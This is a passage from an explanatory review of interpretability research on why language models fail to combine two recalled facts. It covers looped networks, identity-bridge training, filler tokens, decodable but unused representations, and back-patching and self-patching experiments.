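For the second repair, they trained a new network that runs four layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. Everything the layers learn about single facts is available on both passes. This looped network answered 97% of the questions with a practised first fact and an isolated second one, and 84% of those with two isolated facts, although an appendix to the same paper gives about 60% for the latter. On real facts from the Wikidata5M database, the scores for these two kinds of question were 79% and 66%.

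Looping also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the layer-5 state that stands for an entity as a bridge with the layer-1 state of the same entity as a visible token, using cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one). It was −0.003 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. The ordinary network therefore writes the bridge entity almost at right angles to the form its lower layers take as input, like the writer and reader in the river example, so simply routing the state back to those layers may not have been enough.

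A repair can also damage a route that already works. In another variant, the researchers kept the layers separate and trained the upper four on single facts presented as ordinary token vectors. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on questions with only the second fact isolated, but dropped from over 80% to about 6% on questions with only the first fact isolated.

The case for looping is weaker on a harder test. In the experiment above, an isolated fact was about a familiar entity, since each of the 2,000 entities served as the bridge in about 137 training questions on average. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions whose bridge entities appeared in no two-step training question. Both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost none of the test questions. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of a network that passes the bridge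 entity to the second loop as a token vector, and two of them answered almost all of the questions.

That success depended on training the networks to predict only the answer. When Zhang and Chen trained them to predict every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose and then fell. The networks could still recall both facts, and the decline came from the second step. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a read side that already works.

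### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues studied the same failure in existing language models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o. They invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on them in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also contained the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They kept the two-step questions about the other 243 sets for testing, so neither fact in a test question had appeared in a two-step question during training.

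The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they could not, their accuracy was no better than chance. A weak circuit might raise the probability of the right answer without making it the top choice, so the researchers also checked the probabilities in the two open models. The right answers were no more likely than answers taken at random from other questions.

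We can't tell from this result alone which side of the circuit failed. The facts may have been stored in the wrong order, since a model can use the second fact only if it looks that fact up in a later layer than the first. If each fact had been stored in a random layer, the order would have been right about half the time, so this problem alone should have left accuracy near 50%. To rule out the ordering problem, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama's lower layers on the first facts and its middle layers on the second. The model still did no better than about chance.

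They also tried to train the write side directly, by rewarding Llama for a layer-10 state from which they could read the bridge entity. This worked on the training questions but not on the bridge entities in the test questions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the models wrote the bridge entity when they failed to combine the facts, and the ability may have been absent rather than half-formed.

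The models did better when only one fact was invented. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions without written reasoning. No text could have linked these invented people to the answers, so the model must have combined the facts. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 65% of the questions, so it succeeded in a little under a third of the cases where it knew both.

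Balesni and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it resembles the pattern in the 8-layer network, where a new first fact worked as long as the second was practised. Llama's pretraining text probably includes many passages that combine facts about Scala with other facts, and none that do this with Hay's birthplace. Meta has not published that text, so this is a guess.

Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence of a two-step circuit, because a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights, and attention can reach both at once.

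Even that easier version takes a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained base models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. Each test prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by a statement that Bob was born in the same year as Ann and similar statements about two others. The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Llama 3 8B, which had some success in the comparable test by Balesni and colleagues, had trained on about fifteen times as much text.

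### The identity bridge

A bridge entity is the answer to the first step of a two-step question and the subject of the second. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce a vector that raises the score of the token "Hay". Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to the vector that stands for "Hay" as an input. Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail two-step questions because nothing in this training requires the two vectors to match.

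Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this idea in small models. They took the internal state that a model reached after an entity and its first relation and put it where the bridge entity would normally be the input. From this state, the model never gave the right answer for the untrained combinations. They then added training examples, which they call the identity bridge, in which the input was a bridge entity and the right output was the same entity, as in "Hay → Hay". Models trained with these examples could answer two-step questions without having trained on any, and in the simplest version of the task their accuracy was nearly perfect.

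However, the identity bridge also works in a model with a single layer, which has no later layer to carry out a second step. Its attention is uniform, so it adds up the scores that each input token gives to each possible output. For a question with subject a, relations r₁ and r₂, and possible answer c, the total is

score of c = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

The relations favour a category, such as cities over people, but not a particular city. The choice of city therefore depends on W(a, c), the direct link from the subject a to the answer c, although no training example contains both a and c.

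A reduced example shows where this link comes from. Suppose training requires a score of 1 from Russ to Hay, from Hay to Showing and, because of the identity bridge, from Hay to Hay. It sets no requirement for the score from Russ to Showing, q:

| Input | Score for Hay | Score for Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 | q |
| Hay | 1 | 1 |

In this model, gradient descent tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when rows can share a pattern. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when q is 0 and the rows differ, but falls to 2 when q is 1 and the rows are the same. Training therefore tends to link Russ directly to Showing. Without the identity bridge, nothing in training connects Hay as an output to Hay as an input. Swapping Hay with someone else in all the birthplace facts would give an equivalent training problem, so the model cannot learn which city belongs to Russ.

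Lin and colleagues prove that the single-layer model succeeds with the identity bridge and fails without it. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a related result in another simplified setting, where identity examples bring the vectors for the subject and the bridge entity together. Without those examples, the two vectors stay nearly at right angles. Neither proof covers a full transformer.

Larger models appear to use the same shortcut. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations per subject from one to nine, GPT-2's accuracy fell along with the single-layer model's. They also fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace rose for questions the models had learned to answer, but only slightly for those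 they still got wrong. A model can therefore start answering two-step questions after a small addition to its training without completing a two-step circuit.

Stronger regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small, produced something closer to a real second step. The state after the subject and first relation moved towards the state for the bridge entity, and the network answered more of the complicated questions correctly. Lin and colleagues also argue that pretrained models already get a form of identity training when they copy or repeat names in ordinary text. If so, the mismatch would explain failures on newly taught facts better than failures on well-known ones.

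### Large models answering at once

The largest models can now answer many two-step questions without written reasoning. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts would link Tesla to radon, and Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

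GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of them right, and 18% of the three-step questions. Its scores rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. The added numbers are filler tokens, text that has no bearing on the question. Filler also raised Claude Opus 4 from 17% to 31% on two-step questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

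The Gemini results are slightly less certain than the others because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, yet it did worse than Opus 4 on the combined questions. It also followed two or three links perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem and included tables of all the relevant facts. That task needs only text matching, so this success shows that the model can follow a chain when it doesn't have to retrieve each link from its weights.

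How well a model knows the facts still matters. On a set of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A model may recall a fact just well enough to answer a direct question, but too weakly to support a second lookup. The problem would then begin on the write side.

A model's answers can also make it look better at combining facts than it is. Articles about *Imagine* often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could answer the opening question without representing Lennon. It could also have memorised the answer from a text containing the same question. Balesni and colleagues warn both about these false successes and about false failures in artificial tests, where the model is given the facts differently than in ordinary pretraining.

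### What filler tokens add

Older models gained nothing from filler text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found the first measurable gain in Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with counting to 300, five repeats of the problem, or 300 words of meaningless Latin. The cause was unclear from these tests.

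A transformer's structure limits the possible explanations. At each layer, an attention head can read only what earlier positions contain by that layer. If a bridge entity first appears in layer 40, a filler token can read it in layer 41 but can't bring it back to layer 5. Filler therefore adds positions where a model can compute in parallel, but no extra layers. In written reasoning, by contrast, once a model writes "John Lennon", the name returns to the first layer as input. Filler can't provide the route from late layers to early ones that looping does, though it may help when attention carries information poorly or one position has too little room for the computation.

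Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. One task asked for the last letter of a state's capital, which requires finding the capital first. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%, but they helped only when they came after the question. In DeepSeek, they also changed the path information took. At layer 40, the share of the answer position's attention that went to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4% when filler was added. Between 13% and 18% went to the filler tokens, which in turn attended to the question.

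The filler positions held information that affected the answer. In one experiment, DeepSeek had to add a number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. Brauer and colleagues took the attention keys and values at the filler positions from one question and put them into another question with the same number but a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. Other information in the model usually outweighed the inserted keys and values.

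When the models had to add two recalled facts, their mistakes looked much like those of a half-formed circuit. In the wrong answers, the logit lens still showed both numbers at the filler positions but not their sum. The missing sum is unsurprising, since the model was about to give a different answer, but the presence of both numbers suggests that retrieval worked and addition failed. Brauer and colleagues also showed by transplants that these numbers influence the output, but they did not test the wrong answers separately, so the numbers may have been decodable there without being in a form the model could use.

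Filler can help a model even when it holds no information about the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, prevented filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The gain remained on multiplication problems without worked examples. They suggest that it may come from a change in how the model distributes its attention. An improvement with filler therefore does not by itself show that a model had the intermediate result but could not use it to reach the answer.

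Such a gap can close quickly in later models. Baherwani and colleagues tested models on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 23% without filler and 26% with it, while GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without filler. Filler still helped Claude Opus 4.6, raising its score from 62% to 92%. The researchers could not fix the opening words of these three models' responses, which may have affected the scores. Arithmetic also doesn't require a model to use one fact to look up another.

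## Information that can be decoded but is not used

The bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step of a two-step question, is an obvious candidate for unused information. For most other tasks, nobody knows in advance what a model computes on the way to its answer, so researchers guess a variable and train a probe to decode it. They then remove or swap the variable inside the model and check whether the answer changes. If the probe can decode the variable but the intervention doesn't change the answer, the variable is decodable but not causally used, at least at that place and for that task.

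Researchers usually remove information by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along the probe's direction. In the earlier river example, the stream is (8, 6, 2) when the text mentions a river, and the probe's direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 10, so subtracting 10 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (8, 6, 0) leaves (0, 0, 2). The probe now gets 0, while a component that reads only the third number still receives 2. Careful researchers also remove a random direction for comparison. A swap uses activation patching to replace the value with one from another input.

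### Networks trained on tasks with a known solution

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Every closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Two other variables also describe the sequence. Depth is the number of brackets open after each bracket (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example). Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

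The models had two layers with one attention head each. With 20 types of bracket, they chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the opening one was ten or more positions back. Probes could decode all three variables to some extent. They identified the top of the stack every time, and their estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance.

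Removing two dimensions that encoded distance did not reduce accuracy, whereas removing two random dimensions reduced it by about 20 percentage points on average. Removing depth had no effect in harder versions of the task. But when the researchers prevented the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 97 points. Blocking a random position instead lowered accuracy by about one point.

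The researchers tested these variables differently, so the results may not mean that the network uses one and ignores the other two. They blocked attention to test the top of the stack, but removed directions from the stream to test depth and distance. When they removed the direction for the top of the stack too, accuracy fell much less than when they blocked attention. The removal test therefore understated the importance of a variable that the network certainly uses.

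*Represented Is Not Computed* has a more even comparison. Its transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 200/16 = 12.5, which rounds down to 12, and 12 mod 16 is also 12. Three trained networks answered an average of 99.8% of new questions correctly.

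The formula suggests that a network would compute B^D, then the quotient, then the digit. Probes supported this, predicting the quotient at the token that holds D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached only 0.50. However, much of this information could be decoded before training. At that token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score for the quotient and a perfect score.

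The researchers then replaced all the keys and values that the answer positions could read from the D token, in every layer, with those from another question. If the answer positions read the quotient there, a donor question with a different N or B should change the answer, but it never did. When the donor differed only in D, the answer changed to the donor's answer 99.8% of the time. The quotient can be decoded at the D token, but the answer positions read only D from it. The network may still compute a quotient at the answer positions, which the study did not fully analyse.

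Both kinds of network solve their tasks, so neither has a half-formed circuit in the sense of a missing ability. Even small networks that work well can contain decodable information that they don't use.

### Language models whose answers fall short of the probe

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave nine instruction-tuned models short stories about cause and effect, each followed by a yes-or-no question. In 80 items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer follows from the story. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on items that agree with common sense, tested it on these 80, and defined the gap as

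gap = probe accuracy − answer accuracy

The probe was at least 96.9% accurate for every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Probes trained on random labels averaged 64–69% accuracy, well above chance but far below the real probe.

Some of Ding and Zhang's results don't fit their conclusion that the answers models output revert to common sense. A model that relied on common sense would get nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the contradictory ones wrong, but Qwen2.5-7B got 53.7% of the ordinary items and 50% of the contradictory ones right. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to all 80 contradictory items, which was correct for 47.5% of them.

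They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information. They took pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed within each pair. Removing the main direction in which the paired states differed reduced this difference by 96%. Removing a comparable direction taken from nonsense items reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. The information therefore affects the output. The large effect is less surprising than it looks, because they removed the largest difference between the states just before the final readout.

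Adjusting only the state's component along this direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole state with one from a similar item that the model had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a random item. But the replacement came after the last layer, where only the final readout remains, so the model gives the other item's answer. The result therefore measures how often the two items have the same right answer.

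The errors in Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, are harder to attribute to a misunderstood question. Their prompts set one key to a value such as "apple" and another to "banana", with filler after each, then ask for the first key's value. The filler repeats the wrong value 12 times. The researchers separated errors where the model's next token was the wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates from errors where it was not a candidate.

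Qwen2.5-3B was right 20% of the time with 256 filler tokens after each key, and 64% of its errors were wrong candidates. On those errors, a probe of the last layer found the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% halfway through the network and 1.9% at the input. This is good evidence that the model moved the value to the answer position, because the value was not there at the start.

The result was weaker in other settings. With 512 filler tokens, the probe found the right value on 39.0% of such errors. In a second task, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, the figures were 35.4% and 12.4% at the two lengths. Karim and colleagues compare these results with 2%, the chance of guessing correctly among 50 candidates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a stricter baseline for a similar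 task, the chance of picking the right value from those that the prompt assigns. That chance is 50% with two values and 33% with three, so only the 73.9% result is clearly above it.

Qwen2.5-3B was also right 99.9% of the time with 128 filler tokens, so it has a complete circuit for the task, but that circuit fails as the distance grows and the wrong value recurs. With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised its score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The restatements may help the existing circuit, but they also put another copy of the answer close to the question. The researchers designed controls with irrelevant and false restatements but did not report their results.

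### Information that matters only in later layers

A variable can also be decodable in one layer but affect the output only from a later layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations. Each character was a school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor. The characters could not mention their credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from the conversation.

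At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified the partner's level 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for a classifier based on simple features such as sentence length and hedging. By layer 40, its accuracy was close to chance. The speaker's own level, which the prompt describes directly, could be decoded with over 60% accuracy throughout.

To test use, they took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. They added the difference between the two activations to one run, and measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

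effect = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is the probe's confidence in the source conversation's expertise level. If p is 20% in the target run, 70% in the source run and 45% after patching, the effect is 0.5. The average effect was 0.01 for a patch at layer 8 and 0.86 for a patch at layer 36. Random vectors of the same length did not show this pattern.

The layer-8 difference clearly had little influence on the end of the network. But later attention heads can attend to the conversation again, so the model may infer the partner's expertise a second time instead of using the copy that the probe found. The late effect is also hard to interpret, because the probe that measures it sits in a part of the network where partner expertise was barely decodable. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, yet the overall difference in next-token probabilities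 was tiny, on the order of 10⁻⁸. The study therefore doesn't establish that inferred expertise changes what the model writes, and it reports no task failure that could be explained by later layers not using this information.

### Comparing a ranking score with a detection rate

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had labelled 144 of them as hazardous. The model's written advice flagged 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A probe of its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

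AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50%. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold chosen for counting a score as a warning.

AUROC and sensitivity can differ greatly for the same classifier. Suppose two hazardous cases score 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. Every hazardous case ranks above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detects neither hazard, so its sensitivity is 0%, 100 points below its AUROC.

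A fair comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the model. The model's advice is only a yes or a no, and the AUROC of a yes-or-no decision is the average of the sensitivity and the specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that the model correctly leaves alone. The model's sensitivity was 45.1% and its specificity was 84.4%, so its AUROC is (45.1 + 84.4)/2 = 64.8%, 33 points below the probe's. The probe was right on 96% of cases and the model on 70%, an accuracy gap of 26 points.

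The published figures also give a lower limit for the probe's sensitivity. The probe was 96.25% accurate on 400 cases, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have detected 129 of 144, or 89.6%. If all 15 were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged 5.9% of harmless cases, compared with 15.6% for the model. The probe therefore outperformed the model's advice as measured.

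The measured sensitivity also depends on how the researchers scored the advice. They counted a hazard as detected if the response contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". The model often wrote in the third person, advising staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and the original list missed this. A refined list raised the sensitivity to 72.9%, which still differs from the probe's by at least 17 points. A fairer test would compare sensitivities at the same false-alarm rate, with physicians judging the written advice.

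### Other explanations for a gap

The clinical probe may have learned to recognise hazards itself. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer the researchers examined, before the model had done much processing. They averaged the activations over all the words in each case, so a probe could do well by learning which words tend to occur in hazardous cases.

The probe could also have learned where the text came from. One physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right on 320 of 400 cases, or 80%, without assessing any hazard. Testing within each half, and comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone, would show how much the model's processing adds.

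Ding and Zhang's probe has a similar problem. They acknowledge that its labels were partly confounded with question format, and they built stricter items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. These items were the best suited to show that the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's concerned causal direction, but the gap disappeared on them. For both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were right every time.

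Removing a variable may also have no effect because the removal missed a copy. A linear probe finds information in one form, but later components may read it in another form or at another position. Sharma and colleagues trained their depth and distance probes on the output of the last block, after the attention heads had run. When they instead removed depth and distance directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 would be a complete loss. They don't report a random comparison for this test, so some of the fall may be general damage. Still, the result suggests that the network uses this information to direct its attention.

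This objection applies less to the base-digit experiment, because the researchers swapped the complete keys and values. The swap would have carried the quotient to the answer positions whether or not the model encoded it linearly at the D token.

A variable that is useless for the measured task may still be useful for another. In the bracket sequences, depth limits what can come next, because a sequence can end only when no bracket is open, and at the maximum depth the next bracket must close. The experiment measures accuracy only on the choice of closing bracket, so it would not detect a network that used depth for these other predictions. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token position. *Represented Is Not Computed* suggests that a calculation needed at the answer positions may therefore also run at other positions, where the model does not use the result.

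Sometimes a model can use the information but answers incorrectly because of the answer format. Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two arrows, A for one causal direction and B for the other. It was right on 98.8% of the contradictory items, compared with 26.3% when they asked whether one thing caused the other. The correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for A could produce the same result. However, when they offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", again with A always correct, the model scored below 40%. The model can probably use the causal direction but fails to express it as a yes or a no.

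The clinical task has its own format problem. Twenty-one of the physician-written hazards are privacy cases, and sensible advice about a privacy breach may include neither an emergency number nor an instruction to see a doctor.

The right value may also reach the model's output scores but rank below a wrong one. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, because 0 is the highest score. A probe of its last layer could find the right answer on every error, but so could a probe of the two scores, because B's score depends on which answer is right. The information therefore reaches the output, and the model errs because its scores favour A too strongly.

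They tested this by training one probe on the last state and another on the candidate scores. On 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B at the end of its training, the first probe was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, and a finer measure of their predictions showed no detectable difference. Both probes had only about 20 training examples per answer, so the test may have missed a real advantage. In a separate task, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. Probes found the right value for many of the models' wrong answers, but never did better than the models' own scores, which ranked the right value second on 29–41% of errors.

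Karim and colleagues' results may have the same explanation, because they compared their probe with the model's top answer rather than with a probe of its scores. They did find signs of competition in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when they copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs with misleading filler. Copying attention output in layer 33 recovered 18% of the advantage the right value had lost over the wrong one, while copying the last feed-forward layer's output made that loss 20% worse. If other components outweigh the right value, the ability is better described as suppressed than as half-formed.

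### How the cases fare on the first two tests

The first two tests for a half-formed circuit are that the network computes the information and that changing that information leaves the ordinary output the same. The quotient at the D token in the base-digit networks meets the second test best, but it meets the first only in part because much of it could be decoded before training. Depth in the bracket networks is a weaker case because of the results for queries and keys.

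Among the language models, Qwen2.5-3B with 256 filler tokens has the best evidence of passing the first test, but nobody replaced the decoded value with another to see whether the model's wrong answer would change. The causal-direction result fails the second test because removing the direction changed the output. Partner expertise at layer 8 may pass both tests, but only at that layer, and there is no failure for it to explain.

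The clinical study does not show that the first test is met, and it hardly addresses the second. Basu and colleagues added a direction that separates detected from missed hazards, to see whether this would correct errors, but they never removed the probe's hazard direction. At ordinary strength, the addition corrected 5 of 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 5 of the 65 it had detected, about the same as a random direction. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 and made the model miss 4. They also strengthened the 20 features most associated with hazards, out of 3,695 they had identified. This changed none of the decisions, but neither did strengthening random features, so the intervention may have been too weak to be informative.

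The part of a model that uses a piece of information can also exist but respond too weakly to change the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha found some evidence of this in Pythia-1.4B. At a middle layer, they added a vector pointing from the model's wrong answer towards the right one, half as long as the layer's hidden state. This corrected 9 of 324 errors after 1,000 training steps, 239 of 298 after 8,000, and 241 of 271 at the end of training, when a random vector of the same length corrected only 21. The later layers had evidently learned to respond to a strong signal, even though the model still answered wrongly without it. However, the researchers needed the right answer to choose the vector, and the layer they changed differed between checkpoints.

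## Repairing the route by moving a representation

A researcher can copy an activation from one layer to another and let the model continue from there. If the model then correctly answers a question it had got wrong, the copied activation probably held useful information that the model had failed to use at the original layer. This is the most direct way to supply a route, because the information and the components that read it both come from the model itself. The researcher doesn't have to train a probe or change the weights.

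Copying a state from layer 20 back to layer 10 does more than move information. Layers 11 to 20 process the state a second time, so the model gets ten extra layers of computation. The copy also overwrites layer 10's original output, which may have been contributing to the model's error.

### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced this experiment in *Hopping Too Late* and called it back-patching. They used it on two-step questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" They guessed that models often find the bridge entity, John Lennon, so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse.

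They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected questions that it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They ran each question and stored the residual stream at one token position after a chosen layer. Then they ran the question again and wrote the stored state into an earlier layer at the same position. They tried this at the last token of *Imagine* and at the last token of the question.

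For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The highest rate was for Pythia 6.9B, at 134 of 202 questions. Biran and colleagues also report that all the questions the models had already answered correctly stayed correct. That means little, because a question counted as correct if any one pair left the answer intact, and moving a state back by a single layer usually changes it only slightly.

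The layers where back-patching worked suggest two different repairs. At *Imagine*, most successes used states from the early layers, which find the performer. Passing through those layers again repeats the first lookup, so the patch may be strengthening a weak writer. At the last token, most successes moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, which fits a missing second lookup better. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains back-patching only as the first kind of repair. In its account, the early layers recall too little, and a state from deeper in the network makes the later facts in the chain more likely to be recalled.

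Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found evidence for both repairs by sorting the failures into two groups. In the first, the model could perform the second step when a different first step led to the same bridge entity. In the second, it failed at the second step whatever came before it. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the question by inserting the state from that position into a new prompt and checking what the model wrote. In Llama 3 8B, they found it for 60% of the first group but only 18% of the second. Back-patching worked better on the first group. On the second, it usually worked better to copy the state from the end of the first step's description to the last token, which attention had apparently failed to do.

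Each repair did better on one group and worse on the other, so the number of attempts can't easily explain this result. The result is some of the best evidence that these failures have different causes, and that in many of them the bridge entity exists but never reaches the position where the model needs it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, applied the method to facts they had taught the models through fine-tuning. These were real facts from a biomedical and an academic database, and the models could recall at most 6% of them beforehand. They trained the models only on single facts, such as that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, or that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was then which drug targets the proteins expressed in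 the embryo.

After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, the models recalled nearly all of them but could seldom chain two to answer a question. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. More data did not close the gap. Once Qwen2.5-3B had learned at least 100 facts, it answered between 8% and 18% of the chained questions, even after learning 10,000.

To look for usable information inside a model that fails, they used a procedure they call self-patching:

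1. Run the chained question and store the residual stream at the tokens that name the first entity ("embryo"), after every layer.
2. Choose a source layer and a target layer.
3. Run the question again, and at the target layer replace the state at those tokens with the stored state from the source layer.
4. Let the model finish, and record whether its answer is right.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers.

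Unlike back-patching, this also moves states forwards. The result is a square map with one cell for each pair of source and target layers. On the diagonal, where the two layers are the same, the model is unchanged.

| Model | Recalls single facts | Answers chained questions | With written reasoning | With an unrelated state | With self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
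| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Three Llama models showed the same pattern, as did all six models on the academic facts, where self-patching raised scores from 5–8% to 18–31%. The gap was much smaller on a second task, which asked for the one entity that two facts share. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.4% on this task without patching and 95.6% with patching, probably because the answer is the same word the model had learned to give for each fact alone.

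### How usable representations spread during training

Dai and colleagues repeated the scan during fine-tuning, in runs that taught a model only the facts behind one question. Before the model had memorised the facts, hardly any pair of layers helped. Around the time it could recite them, a region of the map away from the diagonal began to give the right answer, which means some layers now held a state that would work if it were moved to a different layer. The region grew with further training, and when it reached the diagonal, the model could answer without the state being moved.

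Among the runs that eventually succeeded, patching between some pair of layers already restored the answer fully in 73% of 26 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% of 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, measured when the model had just memorised the facts. Without patching, the models answered in only 12% and 5% of those runs. This is close to directly observing a half-formed circuit before training completes it.

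In many other runs, the region stopped growing before it reached the diagonal. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which comes only from single facts. Once the model recites these correctly, the loss and gradients are almost zero, so nothing pushes the information towards the layers where a chained question would need it. The same is true of the two-weight network, where a missing reader grows only if some example requires it.

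The map for the full set of facts complicates the idea that the information is merely in the wrong place. The most effective pairs moved states into the middle layers from two groups of layers, one late and one early. A late state may well contain the bridge entity, but an early state, moved forwards past several layers, may contain little more than the name "embryo". In that case the patch may help by removing something the skipped layers had added, and the ability would be suppressed rather than half-formed. Dai and colleagues conclude that both groups of layers store the injected fact, but a successful patch doesn't establish that by itself.

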